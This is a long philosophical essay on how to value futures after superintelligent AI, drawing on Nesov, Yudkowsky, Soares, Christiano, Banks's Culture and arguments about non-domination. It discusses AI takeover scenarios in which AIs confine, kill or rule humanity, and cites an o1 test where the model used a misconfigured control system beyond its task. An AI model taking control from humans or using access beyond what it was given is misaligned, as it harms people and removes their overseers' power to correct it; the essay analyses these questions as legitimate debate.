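The reader who asked Yudkowsky about his line also asked why 20% of the attainable value should be okay when 0.00002% isn't. The example was an AI that gives humanity a small percentage to live on and keeps the rest. The reader expected that even a future with 0.00002% of the value would feel great to the people living in it.

If value is proportional to the number of galaxies, 0.00002% of Nesov's four billion is 800 galaxies. If those galaxies have as many stars as the Milky Way, that is about ten thousand stars for every person now alive. Another reader thought it would be rather disingenuous to warn of bad outcomes for humans while counting hundreds of galaxies of humans among them. This objection seems reasonable, since most people told that AI would probably go badly would not imagine such an outcome.

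One reader replied that both numbers feel like infinity to us now, but they won't feel the same to people who have reached the limit of their share and know they could have had a million times more. The reader asked how you would feel if you learned that your life could have been a million times better and that someone else had decided the version you got was good enough. Another reader answered that if someone plays Russian roulette while holding a lottery ticket, and survives but doesn't win the lottery, the evening has gone okay.

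Both sides may be right, depending on whose lives are counted. Bensinger is probably right that far less than 800 galaxies would satisfy a person's selfish desires, so someone concerned with how existing people will fare has little reason to complain about getting 800. But 800 galaxies must seem like almost nothing next to 800 million to anyone who cares about all the lives there could have been and counts them equally.

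Defining value by gambles makes the second position harder to hold. If the pension is worth 0.00002% of the best feasible future, it is exactly as good as a one-in-five-million chance of that future with extinction otherwise, and a one-in-four-million chance would be better than the pension. Very few people would prefer that gamble, and anyone who wouldn't must think that 800 galaxies hold much more than 0.00002% of the attainable value.

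Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their conclusion isn't intuitively obvious even in a much milder case, where it implies that we should hope for a 60–40 gamble between eutopia and extinction over a guarantee of many futures that seem truly wonderful. They add that hoping for a gamble doesn't make it right to take one on other people's behalf. They also looked for moral views on which a great future would be easy to reach, including views that cap how much value there can be, and found such views surprisingly tricky to specify. Still, refusing the one-in-four-million gamble seems to me at least as reasonable as any theory of value that favours it.

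### Value without control, and control without value

In his practical suggestions, MacAskill treats human control mostly as a means to an end. He wants to prevent a few people from gathering too much power, and he wants advanced AI to have good, reflective values as well as accept correction. His nearer goal is *viatopia*, a state in which society can guide itself towards near-best outcomes, whatever those turn out to be. A viatopia would keep many futures open, so it partly resembles Nesov's long-run freedom to grow, but its "society" could include AIs.

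Suppose the AIs running civilisation spend a thousand years working out what is worth doing, get it right, and do it across four billion galaxies. Humans live well on a few planets under a firm limit on their growth, and for centuries no human has made a decision that mattered to the wider civilisation. If this future has 96% of the best feasible value, Moorhouse and MacAskill would class it as a eutopia, Bensinger as a Strong Utopia and Yudkowsky as okay, though Nesov would still call it permanent disempowerment.

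The example assumes that human control isn't itself part of what makes a future good. If it were, AIs that had found the right moral view might have handed some control back to humans. MacAskill leaves this open because he sets aside whether a great future has to come about through a just or legitimate process. But including control as another factor to multiply by would give it too much weight, since a future that scored zero on control would be worthless however well everyone lived.

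Now suppose humans keep full control. Elected governments make every large decision, the AIs obey, and a hundred billion people live in something like common-sense utopia. Each person owns a thousand digital workers, who are conscious and don't suffer, but whose lives are only 5% as good as they could be. If every mind counts equally and the humans' lives are as good as possible, the civilisation realises about 5% of the value it could have with the same population. No human has been harmed, but this outcome is well short of okay on Yudkowsky's definition.

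The humans in this future pass Nesov's growth test, but the workers fail it if their owners never let them grow. Because humans are in charge, they could free the workers at any time. Moorhouse and MacAskill worry that people in such a world might not notice anything wrong, or might have convenient reasons to believe that digital minds are only tools.

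## Humanity keeps the Solar System and AIs take the rest

Suppose superintelligent AIs permanently leave the Solar System to humanity but take the rest of the reachable universe. People live well in the Solar System and govern themselves. Some writers on AI call this a good outcome and others call it an existential catastrophe, even when they agree on everything that would happen.

### How small the share is

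Nesov takes his figure of 4 billion galaxies from *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), which calculates how far self-copying probes could get before the expansion of space carried the remaining galaxies out of reach. Probes launched at 99% of the speed of light could reach 4.13 billion galaxies, compared with 762 million at 80% and 116 million at 50%.

Armstrong and Sandberg put the number of stars in the Milky Way at 250 billion. If other galaxies are about as large, the 4.13 billion galaxies that the fastest probes could reach contain about a billion trillion stars. Humanity would keep one of them. The same fraction of the Earth's land would be a square less than half a millimetre on a side. The 800 galaxies that Yudkowsky's readers argued over would contain 200 trillion times as many stars as the Solar System.

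Estimates of the total vary, but not by enough to make humanity's share more than tiny. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, estimates that something travelling at the speed of light could still reach 20 billion galaxies, which would make humanity's share about five times smaller. If no probe could go faster than half the speed of light, the share would instead be about 36 times larger.

Even one star would give eight billion people a great deal of energy. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, which is almost 5 × 10¹⁶ watts per person if split equally. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so each share could power the bodies of nearly 500 trillion people. Armstrong and Sandberg think a future civilisation could collect much of this energy by taking Mercury apart and turning half of it into mirrors and other collectors orbiting the Sun. Each batch of collectors would power the mining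 for the next, so on their assumptions the work would take 31 years, with most of the planet mined in the last four.

Storage would take even fewer resources. One gram of diamond made of two kinds of carbon atom, one standing for 0 and the other for 1, could store the connections in every brain in Britain. At that density, about 130 grams would be enough for everyone alive.

The limits on computation would matter once people wanted to expand their minds. Nesov expects the largest minds to need a star each, in which case the Solar System has room for only one. One person could grow that large if everyone else gave up their share, or everyone could grow to one eight-billionth of that size. The AIs would have room for about a billion trillion minds of the largest size.

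The limit on lifespan takes far longer to matter. The Sun will shine much as it does now for about five billion years, while the smallest red dwarfs elsewhere will burn for trillions. People could probably outlast the Sun by storing fuel, but their supply would be fixed. If their numbers doubled, they would have to halve either each person's size or the time they had left.

The AIs could later decide to give people more, but the amount they could give would shrink with time. Ord estimates that in about 150 billion years, the expansion of space will have cut off the Local Group (the Milky Way and the 54 other galaxies bound to it by gravity) from the rest of the universe. After that, the AIs could give people at most those 55 galaxies, even if they had settled billions.

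### The argument from cost

Nesov's argument that an outcome like this is likely, in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, compares what humanity would cost the AIs with how much they would care:

1. Superintelligences care about humanity at least slightly.
2. Once they are far stronger than people, they have all the skill and technology they need, and the only thing they can run short of is matter (with the energy it holds).
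3. Keeping humanity alive and comfortable takes very little matter, so even slight concern is enough to pay for it.
4. The AIs have no use for people, so nothing else they want gives them a reason to treat people badly.
5. A large share of the galaxies would cost the AIs a large share of everything they want, and slight concern doesn't stretch that far.
6. Humanity therefore survives and lives well, but on a tiny share that never grows.

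The premise of slight concern is *minimal alignment*, meaning the AIs care just enough to preserve humanity when doing so takes very few of their resources. Nesov compares this to how people would probably feel about a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. Most of us wouldn't want it to die out or suffer if we could prevent that safely and with almost no effort. He thinks AIs might pick up a similar attitude from training on human writing, or from attempts at alignment that mostly fail. He also thinks the first human-level AIs might refuse to build anything smarter until they knew how to do it safely, which would make later superintelligences more likely to share their attitudes. One reader found that refusal implausible and expected any real AI to build smarter ones anyway.

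AIs that keep people alive would also have to spend resources on keeping them harmless. In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Soares writes that one reason for an AI to kill everyone is that a humanity which has built one superintelligence could build a rival. He thinks it would be easier to take people apart than to watch them forever. Carl Shulman replied that an AI civilisation could assign several superintelligent police to every human, and that running them would take few resources compared with keeping the humans alive. Nesov suggests that people might live without direct access to the physical world, so that they couldn't damage anything in it.

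Step 4 is Nesov's reason for expecting the small share to be pleasant. Farmers cram hens into cages to produce eggs cheaply, and the hens' suffering is a side effect. Similarly, Nesov thinks conquerors and ruling classes have often treated people badly because they wanted labour or tribute. Mature superintelligences could make anything people make, and make it better, so they would gain nothing by exploiting them. They would gain galaxies by limiting humanity to a small share, but almost nothing by also denying people long lives.

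The argument gives more reason to expect humanity to survive than to expect the people now alive to survive. Nesov grants that a sufficiently stingy superintelligence might let everyone die and restart the species later, when it was more convenient. It would use genetic data and internet archives, with AIs standing in for the first human society. He also doubts that humanity's share has to be a place. People might exist as a small part of the computing that goes on everywhere, in which case "the Solar System" only indicates the size of their share.

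Humanity would get a small share and no more across an enormous range of AI concern for people, as long as that concern isn't zero. AIs that valued humanity's survival at a billionth of everything they wanted, or even a billionth of a billionth, could still justify giving up one star in a billion trillion. Neither level of concern would give people as much as 1% of the galaxies. This suggests the arrangement is less fragile than one reader thought. The reader called it very fragile because slightly less concern would lead to extinction and slightly more would lead to real power-sharing.

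### A little sunlight

Yudkowsky thinks humanity should expect to get nothing by default. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (Yudkowsky, 2024) responds to the claim that the Solar System is so large that AIs will have no reason to bother the Earth. Seen from the Sun, the Earth covers about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the sky. An AI that surrounded the Sun with collectors but left a gap for Earth's daylight would lose that fraction of the sunlight it could collect. The same fraction of the fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, which Yudkowsky put at $170 billion, is $77. Yudkowsky argues that an AI won't leave the gap just because the loss is small, as Arnault won't send you $77 just because he can easily afford it.

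Some people hope to pay for the sunlight instead, and they appeal to the economic law of comparative advantage. Yudkowsky accepts the law and gives an example in which two countries both gain from trade, although one is better at making everything. Freedonia needs 26 hours of work to make 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, and Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia makes more of the buns, Sylvania makes more of the hot dogs, and they swap, Freedonia gets the same food with 25 hours of work and Sylvania with 45.

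But the example assumes that the Sylvanians stay alive and keep their country. When cars arrived, owners slaughtered many horses because the animals' work was no longer worth the cost of their hay. Europeans could have traded peacefully with Native Americans, but the land may have been worth more to the Europeans than anything the Native Americans had to sell. An AI would likewise compare what people can produce with the Earth's sunlight to what it could produce with the same sunlight.

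This assumes that AIs would want all the sunlight they could get. Yudkowsky argues that companies will build such AIs because they want AIs to be persistent. He says that if an OpenAI model escaped to the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, OpenAI would call it a failure and build another. He cites a test in which OpenAI asked its model o1 to break into a program and retrieve a secret string. The program had failed to start, so the model searched the network, found a badly configured control system on the testers' machine, and used it to start a new copy of the program that printed the string.

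A reader pointed out that powerful systems can be lazy. Once a win is nearly certain, the Go program AlphaGo often gives up points and finishes only half a point ahead. But AlphaGo's designers trained it only to win, so it gains nothing from a larger margin. Yudkowsky expects an AI trained on many different tasks to end up with many goals, and if even one of them has no upper limit, the AI can always use a little more energy.

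Several readers thought Arnault was a poor example because he has given roughly $100 million to charity. That share of his wealth is over a million times larger than the share of its resources an AI would give up to leave Earth its sunlight. They also thought humanity's request was more sympathetic than a stranger's request for cash, because people would only be asking to keep something they already had. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant that people don't give up even tiny amounts for goals they don't have, not that Arnault does no good in the world. Whether Arnault buys a $77 cookie depends almost entirely on whether he wants to, and very little on his having $170 billion.

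He then made a calculation that someone on the other side of the argument could have made. Eight billion human bodies at 100 watts each need 800 billion watts, about one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that falls on the Earth. Growing their food would take more. An AI that wanted people to live could keep them alive even if the Solar System were tiny.

Yudkowsky and Nesov agree that AIs would spare us if they cared about us even slightly, because doing so would take so few of their resources, but not if they didn't care at all. Nesov says outright that his argument fails without this minimal alignment. They disagree about whether AIs will have it.

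### Whether slight concern is easy to get

In a Q&A after a podcast (*Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A*), Yudkowsky agreed that an AI would need to care only a very tiny bit to spare us, but he thinks making it care even that much is basically as hard as making it care completely. He compared it to writing a computer system that runs an old operating system nearly all the time and Windows 11 once in a while, which would still require someone to write all of Windows 11. Soares agrees that making an AI care a little is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

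Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, disagreed in a reply to Soares. He argued that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that most human societies would spend far more than that on the environment, on strangers they mostly don't care about, on treating fictional characters well, or on gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He expects AIs to have messy preferences too, and thinks there are many ways for a mind to end up caring a little about the civilisation that made it. He could see the chance of this being as low as 50%, but not as low as 10%.

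The Windows comparison is persuasive if engineers have to write concern for humans from scratch. It's less persuasive if training on human writing produces some of that concern unintentionally, as Nesov has in mind. But the comparison does show a danger, because concern that nobody designed may be for the wrong thing. Soares considers it moderately likely that AIs will care a tiny bit about something rather like humans. He notes that people who set out to preserve nature might also decide to end the suffering of wild animals, which would change nature a great deal. AIs that preserved humanity in that spirit might keep a copy adjusted to their taste. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay worried about AIs that care a lot about an extremely distorted version of us and lock people in a pleasure dome.

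This is a problem for the claim that people would live well on their small share. AIs with no use for humans have no selfish reason to mistreat them, but a mistaken idea of what humans need could do as much damage as selfishness. An AI with more resources could also act on its mistake more thoroughly. Nesov's argument therefore requires AIs that understand what humans need as well as care about them a little.

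### When sparing people is expensive

Almost everything AIs would lose by sparing humanity would come from an early delay. Christiano estimates that AIs would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing everyone, mostly because keeping the Earth livable during rapid industrial growth might slow them by about a month. Ord's figures support this. He calculates that each year of delay puts about one part in 5 billion of the affectable universe out of reach, so a month's delay would lose about one part in 60 billion. That is over ten billion times what AIs would lose by leaving humanity the Sun.

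The AIs wouldn't need the Sun for long. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that once the collectors are in place, six hours of the Sun's output would be enough energy to launch probes at every reachable galaxy. Soares mentions that an AI could also burn the biosphere. He recalls, without having checked the figure recently, that burning a square metre of it yields about ten times the energy that area gets from a day's sunlight. Even if that held for the Earth's whole surface, the total would be less than the Sun emits in a thousandth of a second. That would be negligible to an AI that has the Sun, but it might matter to one still building its first factories.

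Patient AIs could easily wait a month, but AIs at war with one another might not be able to, because a few days' lead could decide which of them got most of the universe. Christiano thinks this is the most likely way for humanity to die after a takeover. He also worries that AIs still weak enough for people to threaten might kill people to be safe. Nesov also thinks the remaining danger comes before AIs have an overwhelming advantage. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, considers literal extinction unlikely after a takeover by misaligned AIs but predicts that large fractions of people would die. So even if humanity ends up with the Solar System, many people may have died first.

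One of Yudkowsky's critics argued that what AIs would lose by killing people matters as well. The United States could easily occupy Costa Rica, but it would lose more than it gained, even though it would lose little. Similarly, if people could resist at all, or if other AIs distrusted an AI that had killed people, AIs might lose more by killing people than the few atoms they would gain. Others answered that AIs with advanced weapons could kill everyone before anyone resisted, and that the energy they gained would let them send out more probes sooner.

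History gives some support to both sides. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay imagined a distant successor of today's AIs answering a plea for the Earth. The AI asks what humans did for the Neanderthals or the chimpanzees, and says they set aside a few scraps of low-value land as parks when they didn't have to give up too much. It adds that every earlier generation of AI would want an Earth too. A reader replied that the Earth is probably no larger a share of the Solar System's planetary mass than national parks are of the Earth's land. Nesov answered that the species now in danger are the ones that are hard to save, because people have to notice the damage, agree to stop it, and put up with the inconvenience.

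Nesov is right that a lot of cruelty and neglect happens because people would have to give up too much to prevent it. No species ever went extinct because people refused to give up half a millimetre of ground. But Native Americans lived on land that the newcomers wanted, and the kindness some newcomers felt did little to protect them. People on Earth would be in a similar position during the few decades when AIs were building, and until that ended, it wouldn't help them much that the Sun is only one star among a billion trillion.

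### A good outcome or a catastrophe

Assume that humanity gets through all this and the Solar System is safely ours. One LessWrong commenter thought that this "seems like a good outcome". Shulman observed, in his exchange with Soares, that most people care much more about whether they, their families and their society will be killed than about who controls the cosmic endowment. He thought this gave Soares a duty to be accurate, since telling people they will almost certainly die could frighten many who would shrug at losing the galaxies. (Soares denied misleading anyone. He also suspected that people who say they care mainly about their own circle would find on reflection that they were mistaken.)

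The favourable verdict depends on judging the future by how people fare in it compared with how they fare now. By that standard the verdict is very hard to reject, because a person would have enough energy for 500 trillion bodies and billions of years in which to use it. Someone who wanted to live for trillions of years at a large size might still object, but hardly anyone alive today has such plans.

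Nesov accepts that leaving humanity the Solar System might not count as "doom", but he places it firmly within Bostrom's definition of existential risk, and on his own scale it is strong disempowerment. Soares doesn't rule out a small human future on an asteroid, in an alien zoo, or around a star "if we're lucky", but he says it matters little compared with the loss of everything else. Soares's verdict holds only if humanity had a real chance of more and the value of the future grows with the resources available, so that one star's worth of good lives is almost nothing compared with what there could have been.

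Nesov argues that humanity would lose a great deal by keeping only the Solar System, and compares this with waiting a thousand years before letting machines become superintelligent. At Ord's estimate of how fast galaxies move out of reach, the wait would lose one part in 5 million of them, while going ahead now and ending up with the Solar System would lose all but one star in a billion trillion. Some other disaster might strike during the wait, but Nesov replies that nearly all the serious dangers on that timescale are human-made, and that a world able to agree on such a long pause could probably deal with those too. He concedes that people who put those now living first have a reason to hurry, since nearly everyone alive today would die during the wait. The loss will also seem smaller to anyone who thinks a long pause is politically impossible, because on that view humanity never had the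 option of waiting and keeping the rest.

Another commenter argued that this future isn't necessarily an existential catastrophe. Bostrom wrote about the potential of "Earth-originating intelligent life", and AIs built by humans originate on Earth. On this view, if those AIs fill the galaxies, that life will have realised its potential, with humans as a small and comfortable part of it.

That seems right about the wording, but it doesn't settle whether this future is a catastrophe. Humans survive in this example, so intelligent life from Earth continues with or without the AIs. The AIs matter to the other half of the definition, which concerns the loss of potential for *desirable* development. An AI that turned every galaxy into molecular squiggles would also come from Earth, but Bostrom would be unlikely to count the squiggles as desirable. The commenter accepted that AIs with alien values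 could make this future a catastrophe. The argument that it isn't one therefore also needs the premise that what the AIs do outside the Solar System is worth doing.

Few of the writers in this dispute reject AIs as heirs on principle. Mindplex's *Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything will be fine*, a review of a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, reports a footnote in which they say that Earth-originating life, including superhuman artificial minds, should eventually fill the stars "with fun and wonder". They object only to trying it next year. Nesov's idea of humanity's future also allows for AIs. Another LessWrong commenter went further, saying that AIs would probably look after the cosmos better than people would, and hoped that AIs would learn from people and cooperate with them.

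For anyone who accepts AIs as possible heirs, whether this future is good depends on what the AIs do with everything outside the Solar System. People could have exactly the same lives whether the other stars held a billion trillion flourishing minds or as many heaps of paperclips. The commenter who relied on Bostrom's wording guessed that most people who are content with the Solar System would change their minds if they heard about the paperclips. Those who wouldn't must think that what happens outside the Solar System makes no difference to how good the future is.

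The same commenter argued that AIs that leave a star for humans will probably do broadly good things elsewhere too, because their values can't be completely alien. But the Sun is such a small share of the resources available to AIs that they might leave it to people while caring about almost nothing else we value, and perhaps not even about people. Readers of both Nesov and Yudkowsky suggested that AIs could spare humanity to show other powerful beings, perhaps aliens, that they can be trusted. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would store people's brain states and sell them to aliens.

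The AIs' reason for sparing us would be better evidence of what they would do with the rest of the universe than the fact that they spared us. If they learned to care about people from human writing, they may well have learned to care about friendship, curiosity and jokes too, and other galaxies might be full of those things. But the other galaxies could contain anything if the AIs are keeping us to sell to someone else.

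## Benevolent machines run everything

People who keep the Solar System can at least run it themselves. Suppose instead that superintelligences run everything, including people's own towns, and do it well. They care about people, understand what people need, and show no sign of changing. Everyone lives very well, and no human makes any important decisions about the world.

The Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks wrote about a civilisation much like this, called the Culture, from 1987 until shortly before his death in 2013. People who argue about AI often use it as a shared example, partly because it's hard to find a more attractive one. Banks worked out in some detail who would decide what, though a novel can't show that such a society is possible.

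### Who decides in the Culture

Banks's *A few notes on The Culture* describes some thirty trillion people spread thinly through the galaxy. Most live on Orbitals, rings three million kilometres across that can each hold about 50 billion people. A superintelligence called a Mind usually sits at the hub of each ring and runs its transport, factories and communications. Nobody has to work. People stay young for about three centuries and usually die before they are four hundred.

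On paper, the Culture is extremely democratic. Anyone can call a vote on anything, and everyone affected, human or machine, has one vote. The Hub or another machine then carries out the decision, while humans take turns as liaison officers. Votes count for less on a starship, because the ship is in effect the Mind's body. Banks places the people aboard somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites, though he says even the most arrogant ships at least pretend to listen when people ask for more parkland.

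People can change almost anything about themselves. They can change sex over a year, switch off pain, or release mood-altering drugs from their own glands. Those who don't want to die can choose biological immortality or have their personalities copied into AIs. People can also leave the Culture, but they lose its technology, and its agents make sure they don't start with too great an advantage wherever they go. Whole habitats have left. When ships and habitats voted on whether to fight a war, the minority that opposed it declared itself neutral, and many of its members never rejoined.

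It's much less clear what humans could change if the Minds disagreed. In an interview with Roberts (2014), Banks said that technology in the Culture is absolutely at the command of its humans and AIs, but he also spoke of Minds "running the really complicated stuff". A critic in The New Atlantis (2009) says that the Minds govern. If 40 billion people on an Orbital voted to replace their Mind with a committee of humans, the Mind itself would have to carry out the decision. It might well do so, but only if it was willing, because the humans would have no way to force it.

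One citizen among 50 billion would have hardly any influence even if every Mind vanished. The Minds therefore take very little from any single person, but they do take the influence that humans could only have together.

### An extra lion

In *Amputation of Destiny*, Yudkowsky calls Banks the one to beat among writers of utopias, and then explains why he wouldn't want the Culture. He complains that life there is neither challenging nor surprising, that people ask a Mind for whatever they want, and that they don't seem to get any cleverer in four hundred years. (The last complaint is a little unfair, since some citizens do become AIs, though Banks's notes leave open whether they can grow into Minds.)

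Yudkowsky's main objection is to having the Minds there at all. He compares them to Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia stories. Four children fight the White Witch, but Aslan musters the army and defeats her, so the children hardly affect the outcome. Yudkowsky thinks the plot would make more sense without Aslan. He then asks whether readers who already had long life, good health and the promise of growing would also want new superintelligent beings acting alongside them, or would rather humans stayed the main characters for now.

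For anyone who prefers to stay a main character, he suggests that engineers first build a superintelligence that isn't conscious, isn't a person, and wouldn't fill the galaxy with Minds on our behalf. People would grow at whatever pace was good for them and decide later whom to share the galaxy with. Anyone they created after that might begin life as a Mind, or have a temperament that keeps them from suffering when they are outclassed.

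Yudkowsky says the humans need to be needed, but the Minds don't need them. Banks gave his citizens an outlet for this need in good works, mostly interfering in less fortunate civilisations to help them. He told Roberts that at its worst this is like the lady of the manor taking bread to the villagers, though still better than nothing. Yudkowsky thinks good works can't justify lives that aren't worth living for their own sake. The Minds could do the work better and faster, and one day there would be nobody left to rescue.

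One reader pointed out that at least one of the six billion people then alive would want to become a Mind immediately, and would then overshadow everyone else. Preventing this would require a limit on how fast people could grow. The unconscious superintelligence would presumably have to enforce it, and so would still act as a gatekeeper. Another reader argued that humans do need the Minds, because ambitious people have wrecked one human civilisation after another and only something stronger can stop them.

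Yudkowsky grants that a preference for being the main character isn't conclusive. It also seems to be more about whether humans share the world with a greater someone than about who has power. He objects less to his unconscious machine than to a Mind because the machine wouldn't be somebody, though it might be able to do anything a Mind can do. Anyone who dislikes being at the mercy of something stronger will find little comfort in its lack of feelings.

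### Kind masters

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, objects to being at a machine's mercy, however kind it is. He starts from a 1970 remark by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, that if we're lucky, computers might decide to keep us as pets. Sparrow thinks that needing the luck is already the problem. The New Atlantis quotes Banks using the same words, "If we're lucky," when an interviewer asked him whether gods would really be like his Minds.

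He relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom as *non-domination*. One party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other could make. Interference is arbitrary if the stronger party can do it at will and nothing forces it to respect the weaker party's interests as the weaker party sees them. A horse whose rider lets it wander where it likes still isn't free, because the rider can pull the reins at any moment.

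Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, sets out the argument in premises. Slightly rearranged, they are:

1. People should want to be free.
2. Anyone who wants to be free should want nothing to dominate them.
3. Anything that can interfere arbitrarily in people's choices dominates them, whether or not it ever interferes.
4. A friendly superintelligence could interfere arbitrarily in people's choices.
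5. So people should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

Luck explains the stakes by comparing AI to a plane. Most of us accept a small risk of a crash because the flight will probably end well. If the best possible outcome were a hijacking that everyone survived, we could decide to stay home without knowing the odds.

Luck rejects premise 1 as it stands. He imagines that humanity, spoiled by luxury, decides to attack every alien civilisation that has a superintelligence or might soon build one. If humanity's own AI can't act against human interests, humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. If the AI can, it prevents the attack. Luck thinks the second future is better, even though humanity has a master in it. He concludes that people should want a great deal of freedom, but not so much that they couldn't be stopped for the right reasons.

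This is a good argument for limiting what humanity can do to others, but it gives people no reason to want a master in matters that hurt nobody else, which must include most of what a Mind decides on an Orbital. Luck also mentions parents. The philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that parents should have some unchecked power over their children, because children would lose care and intimacy without it. But parents give up most of that power after about eighteen years, and Luck doesn't claim that adults are like children.

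Premise 2 depends on what freedom is. Many people think a person is free when nobody stops them from doing what they want, and on that view the citizens of the Culture are freer than anyone alive today. Sparrow answers that this view leaves out something many women and employees know from experience. An employee whose boss could sack him on a whim studies the boss's moods and laughs at his jokes, even if the boss never sacks anyone. This grovelling is a harm, but it comes from fear that the boss might act, or hope that flattery works. A superintelligence that was reliably kind and immune to flattery would give people no reason to grovel.

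People would still lose equal standing. Pettit's test is whether citizens can look one another in the eye, and nobody could look a Mind in the eye as an equal, however relaxed they felt about it. That loss matters, but people can reasonably care more about other things. Pettit treats domination as a matter of degree, and Sparrow himself accepts that in some circumstances people should agree to become an AI's pets. Premise 2 therefore gives at most a reason against friendly superintelligence, which other reasons might outweigh.

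Under Premise 3, power can be a form of domination even if it is never used, and Luck tests this on God. An all-powerful God could interfere in anyone's choices, and nobody could remove him, so anyone who accepts the argument should hope there is no God. They should also hope there is no wise and kind alien civilisation that could overpower the Earth but would do so only if that were right. Luck finds the second hope suspect, though Sparrow could accept both results without contradicting himself. The premise also implies that people in a small country already live under domination, because the leader of a nuclear power can kill most of them without asking them. That seems true, and it suggests that people can live decent lives under a good deal of domination.

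Sparrow concentrates on premise 4. He says a superintelligence that interferes only for our own good is still a dictator, though a benevolent one. One that asks people what they want and then does it is more like a servant. But he argues that citizens are free under a government only if they can check it when its reasons don't convince them and, in the last resort, overthrow it. Nobody could overthrow a superintelligence, and it would have the power to harm us even if it were certain never to want to.

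He makes an exception for a machine designed so that it can never want to act against human interests. But he isn't sure it would be an agent, doubts that people could build it, and worries that its fixed idea of our interests might differ from ours. Luck answers the doubt about agency well by pointing out that decent people can't form a desire to torture a child for fun, and nobody considers them lesser agents for that. The other doubts are serious ones about engineering. Researchers disagree about whether AIs will care about people even slightly, so nobody should count on building one whose care can't fail.

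The exception also brings back the problem of the aliens. A machine that can never act against humanity's interests can't stop humanity from committing an atrocity that serves those interests, and a machine that could stop it would be humanity's master by Pettit's definition.

### Many small masters

Sparrow compares friendly AI with a republic whose citizens control their government, but many people have never lived in such a republic. Luck quotes a passage in which Pettit wonders whether only god-like or machine-like creatures could sustain the state he recommends.

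A tenant's landlord, supervisor and immigration officer could each ruin his year without being cruel, just by being tired and losing a form. If fair machines did all these jobs, no human could do this to him any more, and far more of his plans would work out. He would be exchanging several people's limited power over him, which he feels every week, for a single, far greater power that he might never feel. Someone who cares about how many choices people get to make and carry out should think this a good exchange. The Culture also keeps power away from people who crave it. Banks writes that would-be tyrants there mostly end up playing elaborate games.

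People have ways of dealing with bad human rulers. Rulers die, soldiers refuse orders, and subjects can sometimes leave. Under machine government, people would depend on the machines to notice their own mistakes, and Banks's Minds do make mistakes. In his novel *Look to Windward*, the Culture interferes with a people called the Chelgrians and sets off a civil war. Banks told Roberts that the Culture admits the error and learns to take fewer risks. That is better than most governments manage, but the Chelgrians had no way to force the Culture to do either.

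Several superintelligences that checked one another would catch more mistakes than a single one, and people could appeal from one to the next, much as they now appeal to a higher court. This would do less to prevent domination, because if the machines all agreed, humans would have no one else to appeal to.

### When nothing needs doing

People who don't mind having a master might still wonder what their purpose was. Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia* (2024) considers a "solved" world, where machines can do everything people do for a purpose, and do it better. People would lose more than their jobs, because leisure has purposes too. People go running to stay fit, but a pill could do that. Parents read to their children partly to help them learn, but a machine might teach them faster.

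Bostrom thinks people could still enjoy themselves, listen closely to music, and do things for their own sake. They could also set themselves goals that rule out help. For example, a climber who wants to reach the summit on foot can't do so by helicopter. And some purposes depend on who acts. If a father wanted his daughter to visit his grave, sending a robot wouldn't fulfil his wish.

Yudkowsky complains that the Culture's games are incredibly complicated but have no lasting consequences in people's lives, and the same complaint applies to the climb. The daughter's visit to the grave is harder to dismiss, because no Mind could make it in her place. Purposes like hers could fill a life, but they are small, and they would offer nothing to someone who wanted to help decide what becomes of the galaxy.

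### One woman and one choice

Nesov wrote *Superintelligence Can’t Solve the Problem of Deciding What You’ll Do* mostly in reaction to podcasts about Bostrom's book. Besides the comparison with the laws of physics, the piece includes an argument about prediction. Suppose a superintelligence shows you a proof that you will have soup for lunch. You can read the proof and then order a sandwich instead, which makes the proof wrong.

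His readers replied that a superintelligence wouldn't be so clumsy. It could work out what you needed to hear and say it without showing you any proof. One reader compared this to boiling a kettle, where the person who lights the gas doesn't direct every bit of the water but still controls whether it boils. Another wrote that if a machine controls the circumstances of your choices and never fails, you still make the choices, but the machine determines what they are.

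In *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World*, Nesov answers with a standard for judging which decisions are a person's own. He builds it from *hypothetical histories*, detailed accounts of lives the person might live under different influences.

Take Nadia, a cellist whose brother has died. The machines offer her a treatment that would end her grief for good. If they describe it one way she will accept, and if they describe it another way she will refuse, so her actual answer may say more about the description than about her. Nesov's construction would work roughly like this:

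1. Consider every life Nadia could lead, under every possible influence. In some she talks to a priest, in some she moves to the coast, and in some a machine talks her round. What happens in any one life depends partly on luck and on other people. The whole collection depends only on Nadia, because it includes every influence along with how she would respond to it.
2. Throw out the lives in which something else takes over her decisions, for instance by rewriting her brain.
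3. Keep lives in which she can think for herself. Some of them contain no superintelligence or brilliant swindler at all. In others her thinking improves a little, with tools that don't push her either way.
4. See what she decides in the lives that are left. Say she refuses the treatment in 820 out of 1,000, accepts it in 110, and is still undecided in 70.
5. Let the Nadias in those lives settle, as far as possible, which lives should count and how to combine their answers. Most of them might think that a decision made within a month of the funeral should count for less.

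The last step is circular because Nadias help choose which Nadias get a say. Nesov hopes for a *fixpoint*, a set of rules that the people it admits would approve. He doesn't show that one exists or that it is unique. There might be two, for example, if devout and worldly Nadias would each approve rules that admit only their own kind.

If the construction works, Nadia's own decision is to refuse the treatment, and that decision didn't come from a machine. A machine that talked her into the treatment would be overriding her, even if she consented gladly. It also couldn't work out her decision for her, because if it steered the imagined lives, they would no longer show what she would decide. She has to work it out herself, unless she asks for help from inside one of those lives.

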